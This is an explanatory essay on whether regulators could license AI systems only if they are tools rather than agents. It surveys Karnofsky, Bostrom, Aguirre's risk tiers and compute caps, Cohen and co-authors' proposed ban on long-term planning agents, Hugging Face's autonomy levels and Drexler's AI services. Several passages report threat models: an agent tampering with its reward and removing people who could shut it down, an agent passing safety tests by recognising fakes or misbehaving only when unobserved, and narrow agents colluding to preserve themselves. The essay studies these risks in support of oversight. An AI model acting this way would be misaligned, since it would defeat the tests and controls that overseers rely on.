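# Licensing AI systems only if they are tools: the distinction between tool AI and agent AI as a basis for regulation

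## What tools, agents and licences are

Tool AI gives people information or help and leaves the decisions and actions to them. Agent AI pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself, with limited human involvement. Writers on AI safety have drawn this distinction since at least 2012, mostly to argue about which kind of system would be safer to build. A regulator could also use it to decide which AI systems to license, granting a licence only if the developer showed that its system is a tool.

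The rule would be easy to apply to a lot of older software. A route planner, for example, is clearly a tool. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, including tasks they weren't specifically trained on. They are harder to classify because the same model can be a tool or an agent, depending on what people connect it to.

Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants to move its customer database to a cheaper hosting company. She could use the same general-purpose model to help in four ways.

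(A) She asks questions in a chat window. The model explains how to export a database, and she types every command herself.

(B) The model proposes computer commands. Each one runs only after she has approved it.

(C) The model runs commands in a loop, reads the results and continues until the move is finished. It requests her approval only before spending money.

(D) The model gets the goal, the passwords to both hosting accounts and access to the network. It works for days, and she looks at the result at the end of the week.

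A is clearly a tool and D an agent. B formally leaves every action to a person, but she may give little scrutiny to the two-hundredth command she approves late at night. C is already an agent, with one narrow checkpoint. Deleting the old database costs no money, so the owner in C would never be asked to approve it.

### Model, scaffold and system

All four cases use the same model with the same weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can write the command that deletes a database, but it cannot run that command.

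The scaffold is the software around the model that runs commands and gives the model memory, access to other programs and a loop. It sends the model the goal and a record of previous steps. The model returns text that includes a command in an agreed format. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money. The difference between B and C can be a few lines of code that determine whether the scaffold waits for a person before running a command. C and D differ mostly in passwords, network access and how long the system is allowed to run. The deployed system includes the model, the scaffold, the permissions and any arrangement for a person to monitor it.

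A model's weights do limit how far down the list it can usefully go. A weak model in configuration D would get stuck in the first hour, and a developer can train a model specifically for long stretches of independent work. But an inspector can't tell from the weights which of the four configurations a particular customer is running.

Commercial practice already works this way. Mayer Brown's guide *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy in a business as the degree to which the company allows it to start or complete actions, and one agent may have different levels for different tasks. The European Commission's November 2026 proposal for a Digital Fairness Act would give consumers a similar choice. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a person using a shopping agent for the first time would have to choose whether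 to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. Those options are close to B, C and D, and the consumer could switch between them at any time.

The same model can also be released with different safeguards. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how the AI company Anthropic released one model as two products in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

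A regulator therefore has to choose between licensing the weights and licensing a deployed system. A licence for the weights would cover A to D at once. A licence for a deployed system could cover B alone, but it would stop describing the running system as soon as somebody changed a setting. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) warns that an update to a personal agent can change the legal analysis if it adds a data source, permits a new action or reduces human oversight, even if the product's purpose stays the same.

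### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction in its present form comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 charity review by Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He explained why GiveWell would not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. One of his objections was that the institute took for granted that such a machine would be an agent, built to maximise some quantity.

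His counter-example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The program is not built to maximise some quantity in the world, so nothing in its design would lead it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky then described each kind of program as two steps. In both, the first step is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can build a tool instead of an agent, and he thought nearly all existing software allowed this. Watson, the program that had played the quiz show Jeopardy!,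 could instead list its top answers with a score beside each. He had an intuition that intelligence in general can be separated into these steps, but admitted that he did not hold it with high confidence.

In the shop, the scaffold displays the model's proposed command in A and B and executes it in C and D, so the separation Karnofsky wanted does exist in present systems, but in the scaffold. The first step has mostly disappeared in the form he described. A general-purpose model produces a proposed command rather than a table of actions scored on a known parameter. On request, it also produces an explanation, which may or may not reflect how it arrived at the command. Karnofsky expected a tool to give people a transparent view of its reasoning, which configuration B doesn't automatically provide.

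Two of his answers to critics bear directly on regulation. Some critics said that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that the program could treat its data as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe queries it could make, and recommend further collection to its users. He also said that people could drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but each dropped approval moves the system from B towards C.

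Others had told him that people would build agents anyway, in a race for power. In that case, he wrote, the appropriate response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He didn't say which measures, but a licence is an obvious candidate. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, wrote a reply devoted to tool AI alone.)

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced systems into four types in his book *Superintelligence*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly toward very long-range goals. A tool, unlike the other three, is not directed at goals. In the shop, configuration A serves as an oracle and C as a genie. D is also a genie if its job is to move one database. If the owner told it to keep the shop's computers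 running as cheaply as possible, with no end date, D would look more like a small sovereign.

Bostrom also observed in his chapter that the types can imitate one another, according to the online reading guide *Superintelligence 15*. For example, an oracle that gives step-by-step instructions gets its user much of what a genie would. In his view, the types offer people different ways of keeping control but could ultimately achieve about the same things.

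The guide separates two scales that Bostrom's types combine. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts on a set of preferences, and oversight is the degree to which people have an ongoing say in what it does. A program that endlessly read scientific papers and turned them into popular books, without trying to bring about any particular outcome, would score low on both. The four configurations differ mainly in oversight. Any tendency to pursue goals that the model acquired in training is in its weights, so it is present in the chat window too. Karnofsky's tool has no driving aim, whereas a tool under a licensing rule is a system that leaves decisions to people, so a regulator can confirm that people make the decisions without learning whether the model has aims.

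### "Agent" in law

The word "agent" has an older meaning in law, different from its meaning in AI. A legal agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and who can bind the principal by acting within the authority given. An estate agent with strict instructions and no discretion is still an agent in this sense.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt borrows from this body of law and defines AI agents as autonomous systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Eliza Mik, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in *AI Agents: Tools or … Actors?* (2025), points out that the legal and technical meanings of "agent" differ, as Kolt acknowledges. Software is not a legal person and cannot bear liability. Mik also finds that Kolt says too little about when a tool becomes an actor and whether autonomy is a question of degree.

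Some new rules about "AI agents" concern agency in the legal sense, which means acting on someone's behalf. The Commission's proposal assumes that a shopping agent following a consumer's instructions acts for that consumer. According to William Fry, the proposal's definition includes systems under human oversight, so an assistant whose user confirms every purchase would probably count. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Estonia's government has drafted a register in which an "agent code" would link each agent to a person, so that authorities could check on whose behalf it was acting. The code is meant to identify that person, not to set how much the software may do unsupervised.

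### Licences, safety cases and safe harbours

A licence is official permission that a person or company must obtain before developing or deploying a system. Under ordinary liability law, a company can proceed without permission, and anyone it injures has to make a case against it afterwards. Under licensing, the regulator decides beforehand, and the applicant usually bears the burden of proof, so the regulator refuses permission if it is still in doubt.

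Unlike a licensing system, a bill that Anthropic circulated among US lawmakers in October 2026 would allow AI models by default. The federal government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there were an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* in The Straits Times. If two competent testers disagreed about whether a system could evade supervision, a licensing authority could refuse permission because of that disagreement, but a judge asked to find an imminent risk would probably refuse to block the system.

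In some licensing systems, applicants meet their burden of proof with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For configuration B, the main claim might be that the assistant cannot change anything on the shop's computers without the owner's approval. That claim depends on three others: every route from the model to the computers passes through the approval step, the model cannot alter that step, and the owner understands what she approves. The evidence could include the scaffold's code, the results of tests in which hired attackers tried to bypass the approval step, and a trial in which testers planted harmful commands and counted how many the owners rejected. The claim that the owner understands what she approves seems the hardest to support.

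For configuration D, the main claim is false. Its developer would need a different argument, for instance that the passwords give access to so little that no serious harm could follow. Whether a regulator would consider that argument depends on how it uses tool status, and there are at least three ways it could do so.

The strict use makes tool status a condition of any licence, so D would be unlawful however good its safety case. A milder regime would put tools in a lighter tier of duties, and D could still get a licence by meeting heavier ones. Anthony Aguirre's proposal, the nearest detailed one, treats low autonomy this way. Tool status could instead serve as a safe harbour, which exempts developers who meet its conditions from stricter liability or duties. D might then need no permission, but its developer would face the stricter rules if it did harm.

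The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has a provision similar to the safe harbour. Providers of high-risk systems who follow the standard EN 18286 are presumed to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains. Following the standard is voluntary, and the presumption is weaker than an exemption because providers must still meet the requirement.

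Misclassifying a system is more serious under some of the three uses than others. Suppose the owner in B approves everything without reading it, so that in practice the system works like C. Under the strict use, the regulator has then licensed an agent, which the rule was meant to prevent. Under a safe harbour, a court could look at the records after an accident and withhold the protection. The strict use therefore needs the most exact definition at the earliest stage, when the regulator decides whether to grant a licence.

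### Whether any jurisdiction does this

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to license general-purpose AI according to whether it is a tool. In the United States, Perez notes that the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Federal policy has stayed largely voluntary. *United States*, Tam's overview from late November, describes bipartisan bills, not yet enacted, for audits, pre-deployment evaluations and shutdown mechanisms. A Senate draft would add a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The states have gone further. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties can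 apply whether or not a developer's system is a tool.

Governments elsewhere are writing rules with agents in mind. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer has compared thirteen instruments on systems capable of sustained, multi-step autonomous action, including the EU AI Act and a Japanese statute, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). The EU AI Act assigns duties by risk and by a company's role as developer or deployer. Perez lists eight countries, including Australia, Canada, India and the United Kingdom, that had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Perez also surveys forty AI governance instruments and finds binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven. That survey looked for powers to stop AI, not for licences, so a licensing rule could still exist somewhere, perhaps a minor or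 very recent one.

The closest thing in current practice may be British financial regulation. If an assistant that explains a household's spending later recommends loans or helps with applications, its provider might need authorisation as a credit broker. The Legal 500 reports that the Financial Conduct Authority has said the assessment depends on the activities the agent actually performs. But the authorisation is for the business of credit broking, so a person doing the same work by telephone could need it too, and an agent that spent a week unsupervised moving a shop's database would not.

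## The case for licensing tools and restricting agents

No government appears to license AI on this basis, but several researchers want the law to be much stricter with agents than with tools. The most detailed proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst risks arise when one system combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks it can take on or learn) and intelligence (competence at those tasks).

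A lot of software has one or two of these properties. A bot that bids in online auctions acts without supervision but can do nothing else. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could play only Go. A small language model can discuss any subject, but not well. People have all three properties, and Aguirre thinks this combination makes them so different from existing software. A system that had all three at expert level could replace people entirely, and its owner could also copy it and run it much faster than a person works.

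Aguirre also worries about control. A chess program may make a move that nobody foresaw, but it can only make chess moves. With a general-purpose model, even the kinds of thing it will do are hard to foresee, and GPT-4 acquired abilities that its developers neither intended nor predicted. When a person reads the output and decides what to do, an unexpected result has no effect until that person acts on it, whereas an autonomous system can act on it before anyone has looked. Aguirre expects that a system well beyond human ability in all three respects would have its own goals and every incentive to improve itself, and he doesn't believe people could control something they could neither understand nor predict.

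His term "Tool AI" is broader than Karnofsky's "tool". It covers any AI that remains an instrument under human control, including the auction bot and other narrow agents. He calls a system "passive" if it leaves the action to people.

### Five tiers of duties

Aguirre proposes that regulators sort AI systems into five risk tiers, based mostly on how many of the three properties each system has in strong form.

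| Tier | Systems covered | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Dependent on risk and use, possibly including an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level, and independent audits |
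| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees such a limit, plus controllability, cybersecurity, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Above either cap on computation | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

A passive model that matches human experts across a wide range of subjects is strong in generality and intelligence, so it belongs in RT-2. Its developer has to register before training it, then win approval for a safety case and let independent auditors attack the system, both with and without access to its internals. If the same model were strongly autonomous, it would move up one tier to RT-3, and its developer would have more duties.

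A delivery robot that works alone all day may face lighter regulation. If it does a single job less well than an expert would, it is strong only in autonomy and falls in RT-1, where its developer doesn't have to register anything. Under a tools-only rule, by contrast, the expert model could get a licence and the robot could not.

Even under RT-3, a developer who met every requirement could in principle get a licence for a system strong in all three properties, which the strict rule would never allow. Aguirre does not want anyone to build what he calls full AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that matches or beats top human experts at essentially all mental work, and he hopes the legal burden will deter companies from trying.

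Aguirre also suggests an exception to the tiers. He thinks a narrow, passive AI with an expert's knowledge of viruses should probably go into a higher tier than its properties alone would put it in.

Aguirre counts a system's autonomy as strong if the system can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. Autonomy also counts as strong if somebody could easily make the system do these things. Self-driving cars, robots and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 and image classifiers do not. A system is passive if it can hardly take actions or do complex multi-step tasks without direct human involvement and control, even after modest modification.

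Under both tests, regulators consider more than the configuration an applicant submits. A developer who removes the loop and the passwords from an agent has not made it passive if a customer can restore them in an afternoon, so the four arrangements in the online shop would probably all get the same classification. Aguirre likewise wants regulators assessing a widely available model to assume that people will remove any guardrail they can.

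### Strict liability and the safe harbours

Licensing agencies take a long time to set up. The EU AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. Aguirre would therefore start with liability, which legislators could change without first writing detailed technical standards.

Suppose an AI system manages a hospital's pharmacy and orders a fatal dose for a patient. Under fault-based liability, the usual standard in the United States, the patient's family must show that somebody was at fault, for example that the developer was careless in training a network whose workings nobody understands. Under strict liability, the family needs to show only that the system caused the death. American courts already apply strict liability to keeping wild animals and to abnormally dangerous activities such as transporting explosives. Aguirre would extend it to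 creating and operating AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable.

The liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system would be liable and they would have to divide the bill among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

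A developer could qualify for ordinary fault-based liability under any one of five safe harbours. Three correspond to the three properties and cover systems that are weak (roughly below human expert level at their intended tasks), narrow (limited to a fixed set of tasks) or passive. The fourth covers systems with guarantees of safety, security and control, and the fifth covers systems that use little computation. To claim a safe harbour, the developer submits a safety case to an agency or to an auditor the agency has accredited, except that the computation safe harbour requires only a credible estimate of the amount used. A small company with a small agent would probably take that route, and so would not have to argue about autonomy.

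Aguirre expects companies to respond by building systems that lack at least one of the three properties. Over time, complying with regulation would itself become a safe harbour, and the earlier safe harbours would turn into the lighter tiers. He wants tiers and caps as well as liability because, he writes, liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks to the public. A company can pay for damage only up to what it owns, and it can be sued only if someone survives to sue it.

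### Caps on computation

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a neural network takes an enormous number of them, because each example slightly adjusts billions of weights. The same unit measures the work of running a finished model, usually as a rate in FLOP per second.

Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training an AI system and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. By the estimate he uses, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the training limit allows roughly fifty times as much. No system trained by March 2025 had reached that limit.

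The second cap limits the speed of computation to 10^20 FLOP per second. The original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly one thirty-thousandth of that, to produce text as fast as a person thinks. Models that reason at length before answering need far more. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model of this kind, used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. People solve such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have needed around 10^20 FLOP per second to match them. Under the cap, a system that needs as much computation as o3 could work at about human speed, but not a hundred times faster.

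Developers might try to get round the training cap by splitting the work. Aguirre's method of counting compute includes data preparation, later fine-tuning and the training of any larger model used to generate examples for a smaller one. A company therefore could not train a giant model with 10^28 FLOP, teach a small model to imitate it and then declare only the compute used to train the small one.

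He relies on the chips for enforcement. Very few companies make the specialised hardware needed to train AI, and the chips can include security features like those that let owners lock stolen phones. A chip could report how much work it has done and stop unless a remote authority keeps renewing its permission. Reporting duties would begin well below the caps, at 10^25 FLOP for training or 10^18 FLOP per second for running.

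The caps apply to every AI system. A perfectly passive model that took 10^28 FLOP to train would be in RT-4, and its developer could not get a licence by proving it was passive.

Aguirre admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The proxy also goes out of date. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that pace, something that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in five years. He accepts that governments might have to keep lowering the limit or replace it with rules based on risk or capability.

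### Why he would rather wait

A licensing regime that delays powerful agents also delays whatever good they might do. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of his chapter on tools, Aguirre replies that people can get almost everything they want from AI without the dangerous combination. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. There are already many physicists and biologists, and better tools would make them faster. Cures for some diseases would still arrive later than they might have, which he acknowledges is a real drawback.

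He weighs that loss against an error that nobody could correct. Almost everyone still gets the benefits if people wait until they know how to build autonomous, general and highly capable systems safely, but building them too early may leave nobody to benefit. Let p be the chance of permanent disaster from building now, q the chance from building later, L the loss in a disaster and D the loss from the delay. Waiting is better when (p − q) × L is greater than D. Since L includes the whole human future, even a small reduction in the chance of disaster can justify a long delay.

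But the difference exists only if researchers use the extra years to learn something about safety and rival countries wait too. Aguirre says that at least the United States and China must each decide against superintelligence and then agree on a way to verify compliance. "Almost everyone" also leaves out the people who would die of curable diseases in the meantime. These objections affect how long a delay is worth having, but the asymmetry between a late benefit and an irreversible loss remains, and it seems to me the strongest part of his case.

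He applies the same reasoning to when a regulator should step in. Once a company has spent a lot of money training a system, it will be under pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it, so RT-3 requires approval before training begins.

In his chapter on what people should build instead, he does not promise that tools are safe. His answer to whether people can manage them is "a clear...maybe". He warns that a capable tool could give one malicious person the equivalent of a hired team of weapons chemists, and he expects fraud, manipulation and lost jobs. He thinks decent institutions could cope with these problems as they do with other powerful technologies. But he limited that judgement to systems about as capable as the best of March 2025, and developers have since built much more capable ones.

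### Keeping a capable system passive

Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be especially hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A system that is easy to make autonomous fails his test for passivity. If this difficulty holds for the most capable models, almost none of them could use the passive safe harbour, and they would fall into RT-3 even if their developers sold them only as chat programs.

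He offers two remedies. The first is an "oracle" trained to avoid questions about what to do. This might suit a chemist who wants to know whether a compound is stable, but it would give little help to a shop owner who asks how to move her database. People who have a copy of the weights can also often remove such habits with further training. The second remedy is a "myopic" system deliberately made bad at planning.

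Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a related design in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The AI works with one human operator in a sealed room, in separate episodes, and is designed to maximize only the reward it gets within the current episode. The operator presses a button to leave, which ends the episode before the door opens. The AI might be able to predict accurately how its advice would affect the outside world, but it would have no incentive to influence those effects because they come too late to change its reward. Cohen thinks people could build this, but he admits that a sealed room is inconvenient for a business that wants to connect the AI to the economy.

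### Agents that no test can clear

Cohen wants to ban agents without a limit of this kind if they exceed a certain level of capability. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024), published in *Science* and co-written by Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, makes the case. It focuses on long-term planning agents, defined as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

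The main example is a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to get more. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen argued that the danger follows from two premises. The first is that very advanced reinforcement learners will probably be very good at maximising reward. The second is that maximising reward fully requires removing anything that might threaten it, including people who can switch the system off.

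An earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gives the longer argument. If an operator types a score into a computer every evening, and a program receives that number as its reward, everything the program has observed fits two hypotheses. Reward may depend on the quality of the work, or it may depend on the number in the computer. A program that forms hypotheses as well as people do will think of both, and if it would lose little by experimenting, it has a reason to change the number and see what happens. If the number turns out to determine the reward, the program can give itself the top score every day, and its remaining problem is that someone might take the computer back. It can never reduce that chance to zero, so it always has a use for more resources and protection.

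The conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the program can take control and that it does not rule out in advance that tampering could bring high reward. Cohen finds the second assumption less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences. He also grants that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even magnificent, but says nobody knows how to identify or build them.

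When he gave the interview, his argument applied only partly to chatbots, which he called weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, so the argument probably applies better to current models.

A regulator would normally deal with such doubts by requiring tests. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre that Russell directs, explains why these may fail. To find out whether a system would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity, and a system that takes a real opportunity has escaped. Testers can offer a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognises it as fake has a reason to behave well, because it will be deployed only if it passes.

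Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a system would escape if it could. Harmless systems always pass the regulator's test, and dangerous ones pass 10 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4 per cent. If dangerous systems recognise the test and always pass, the chance stays at 30 per cent, however many times the test is repeated.

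Cohen adds that the failure could come without warning, because even hundreds of published successes on systems that could not recognise a test would not apply to the first system that could. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, writes that an agent might also pass tests by behaving well until a particular date, or by misbehaving only when its supervisors are not paying attention.

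This is also the best argument for using tool status as a condition of a licence. If tests cannot establish how a capable agent will behave, a regulator might do better to ask what the system can do without a person. The answer depends partly on the system's permissions and connections, which an inspector can examine without predicting its choices. Cohen and his co-authors don't make this argument, and they propose a different dividing line.

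### What Cohen and his co-authors would ban

"Regulating advanced artificial agents" chiefly argues that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents), as quoted by CHAI. It also calls for strict controls on the resources needed to build them. The ban would cover development itself, because a system that nobody can safely test is dangerous even in the laboratory.

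Cohen and his co-authors would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous capabilities. Osogami notes that they don't state how much is enough, and that training computation is the only specific measure they suggest. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen thought a safe threshold might be 10 to the twenty-something FLOP, or perhaps 10 to the thirty-something. He proposed that experts first list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate the computation and the kind of training that could produce them. He accepts that acting before the science is ready would mean banning some harmless systems. He would relax the ban once researchers could show that particular designs were safe.

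Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. An excellent imitator might do superhuman calculations internally, but its essays would be about as good as those of the person it was copying. Cohen recognised that someone might retrain the imitator to use this hidden ability for another goal, though he was unsure how easy this would be. Aguirre's passive systems have much the same weakness, so both proposals need some control over what happens to a model after approval.

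The ban has had a cautious reception. *Science* readers who write standards have stopped short of adopting it: *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes the warning seriously but advises developers only to use "great caution" with agents. Bengio has continued to stress planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with others, argues that any AI plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time, so the ability to plan far ahead is especially dangerous. The paper also gives some support to Aguirre's lighter treatment of narrow systems, which are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape. But it warns that narrow agents bent on preserving themselves could work together, or that one might find a way to build a more capable successor. (Its proposed alternative,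 Scientist AI, is a design meant to have no goals.)

### Five levels of autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, object to building fully autonomous agents. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), ranks systems on five levels by how much of a program's operation the model controls. A customer's email to the online shop can illustrate the levels.

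1. A simple processor summarises the email on a screen. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. A router lets the model decide whether the email goes to the refunds queue or the deliveries queue.
3. In a tool call, the model chooses one of the functions that the developer supplied and fills in the details, such as the order number and the amount to refund.
4. A multi-step agent keeps choosing and running those functions until the model decides that the complaint is settled.
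5. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop before the fifth level, at which a system writes and runs its own code. At the first four levels, developers control which code the system can use, so they can, for instance, block all communication with outsiders. A fifth-level system may create a security breach that no developer foresaw, or override the limits people set for it.

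They reached this view by collecting descriptions of agents from product pages, surveys, news reports and research, then working out how greater autonomy would affect values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. Some benefits grow with autonomy, including how much help a user gets, but so do many risks. A wrong answer from a first-level system is a single error, but a multi-step agent can base twenty further steps on it. They argue carefully about how harm could happen but do not measure how often agents at each level cause it.

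Mitchell and colleagues cite as a historical parallel a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People then compared the different warning systems and discovered the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify giving up this kind of human check.

They define the fifth level in two ways. In the ranking, creating and executing new code is enough, but elsewhere they describe full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant that writes a short script and runs it on an isolated computer with no network connection meets the first description and arguably not the second. A law that used the first description to ban fifth-level systems would therefore ban a product that programmers now use every day.

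### Where the three lines fall

Imagine a program that prints ten-year strategies for a company. Its developer trained it by reinforcement learning to prefer whatever strategy would most increase the company's value. It has no network access, and the executives carry out every step themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues would class a program that ranks long-term plans, but leaves people to carry them out, as a simple processor, the lowest level on their scale. Aguirre might accept it as passive if nobody could easily turn it into something that acted alone. An expert-level version that could advise on anything would then fall in tier RT-2 and be free of strict liability. Cohen and colleagues would prohibit the program if it were capable enough, because their definition covers any algorithm that produces long-term plans, whoever carries them out. A tools-only licensing rule would therefore allow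 the program they most want to stop. Karnofsky's example of a safe tool, Google Maps, also ranks plans by how well they serve a goal, but its plans cover only a single car journey.

These approaches treat the isolated coding assistant in nearly the opposite way. It may be on the forbidden fifth level of the Hugging Face ranking, but a ban on long-term planning would not cover it if it only wrote short scripts. Aguirre would judge it by how general and capable it was, and by how much someone could make it do without supervision.

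None of the three proposals is a strict tools-only licence. Aguirre would license agents under heavier duties. Cohen and his co-authors would ban one class of planners but do not propose licensing everything else. Mitchell and her colleagues ask developers to adopt their levels and build reliable ways for people to override a system, but they do not set out a licensing scheme. Two other papers come closer to a legal limit on agency itself. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) suggests keeping systems above some threshold of agency out of fields such as energy, finance and health care, and *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes maximum agency levels binding on all developers.

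Russell and Aguirre agree on some points. Russell, who co-wrote the *Science* article, endorses Aguirre's essay on its website, Keep the Future Human. There he calls creating AGI suicidal and agrees that people can get the enormous benefits without it. Aguirre has since published another essay, *Control Inversion*, which claims in its subtitle that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it.

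They differ on how long the restrictions should last. Cohen would lift his ban when researchers learn to build long-term planning agents that decline a chance to escape. Aguirre allows that people may one day choose to build more autonomous systems, after a worldwide discussion and with strong safety guarantees. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control over AI permanently, even if it becomes as capable as they are.

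## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, who worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected companies to want agents much less than the proposals to restrict them assume. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a large collection of separate AI services could eventually do almost any task better than people can, without a general-purpose agent that pursues its own goals. He calls this model comprehensive AI services.

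Karnofsky wanted a single program that would advise its user and take no action. Drexler described a collection of services, each with a limited job. Some only answer questions, while others take actions such as driving cars or running experiments.

### How AI research could automate itself

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could design an even better machine. Drexler thinks the explosion could happen without any machine rewriting itself, whereas writers on AI risk have mostly imagined one machine that does so repeatedly.

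AI improves through research and development, which consists of many loosely connected jobs. One team develops a training algorithm, another puts together a benchmark, and another designs chips. No team needs to be good at everything. If AI can gradually take over any task that people do, it can gradually take over these jobs too. Automating each job speeds up the rest, including the work of automating the next one.

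By 2017 researchers were already using programs to search for better network designs. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and Drexler expected this to need human insight for some time. The search program doesn't have to change itself to produce a new network.

He also separates learning from competence. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and people would still call her intelligent. A released AI system can work permanently without learning anything new. The developer freezes it after training, so a tester can examine the same version that customers will use.

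### What makes a service bounded

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. His simplest example is translation. A translation system receives a text and returns a translation. Knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve its work, so it might contain more knowledge about the world than any person has. Even then, controlling later events would not help it do its job, which ends when it returns the translation.

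Drexler thinks a bounded task removes the endless need for resources that Cohen expects of reward-maximising agents. If developers select translation systems for quality and low cost, selection tends to remove systems that use computation for anything else. But an unrelated tendency that used almost no computation could survive, so someone would still have to test the finished system.

To be comprehensive, the collection must also be able to acquire new abilities, and Drexler treats developing them as another service. Suppose a hospital buys a new kind of scanner. One service asks the doctors what they need to see in the images, others design and build a program to read them, and rival services look for mistakes in the program. The finished program can read scans but can't build anything. Other services built the ones that developed it, but no single system needs all the abilities.

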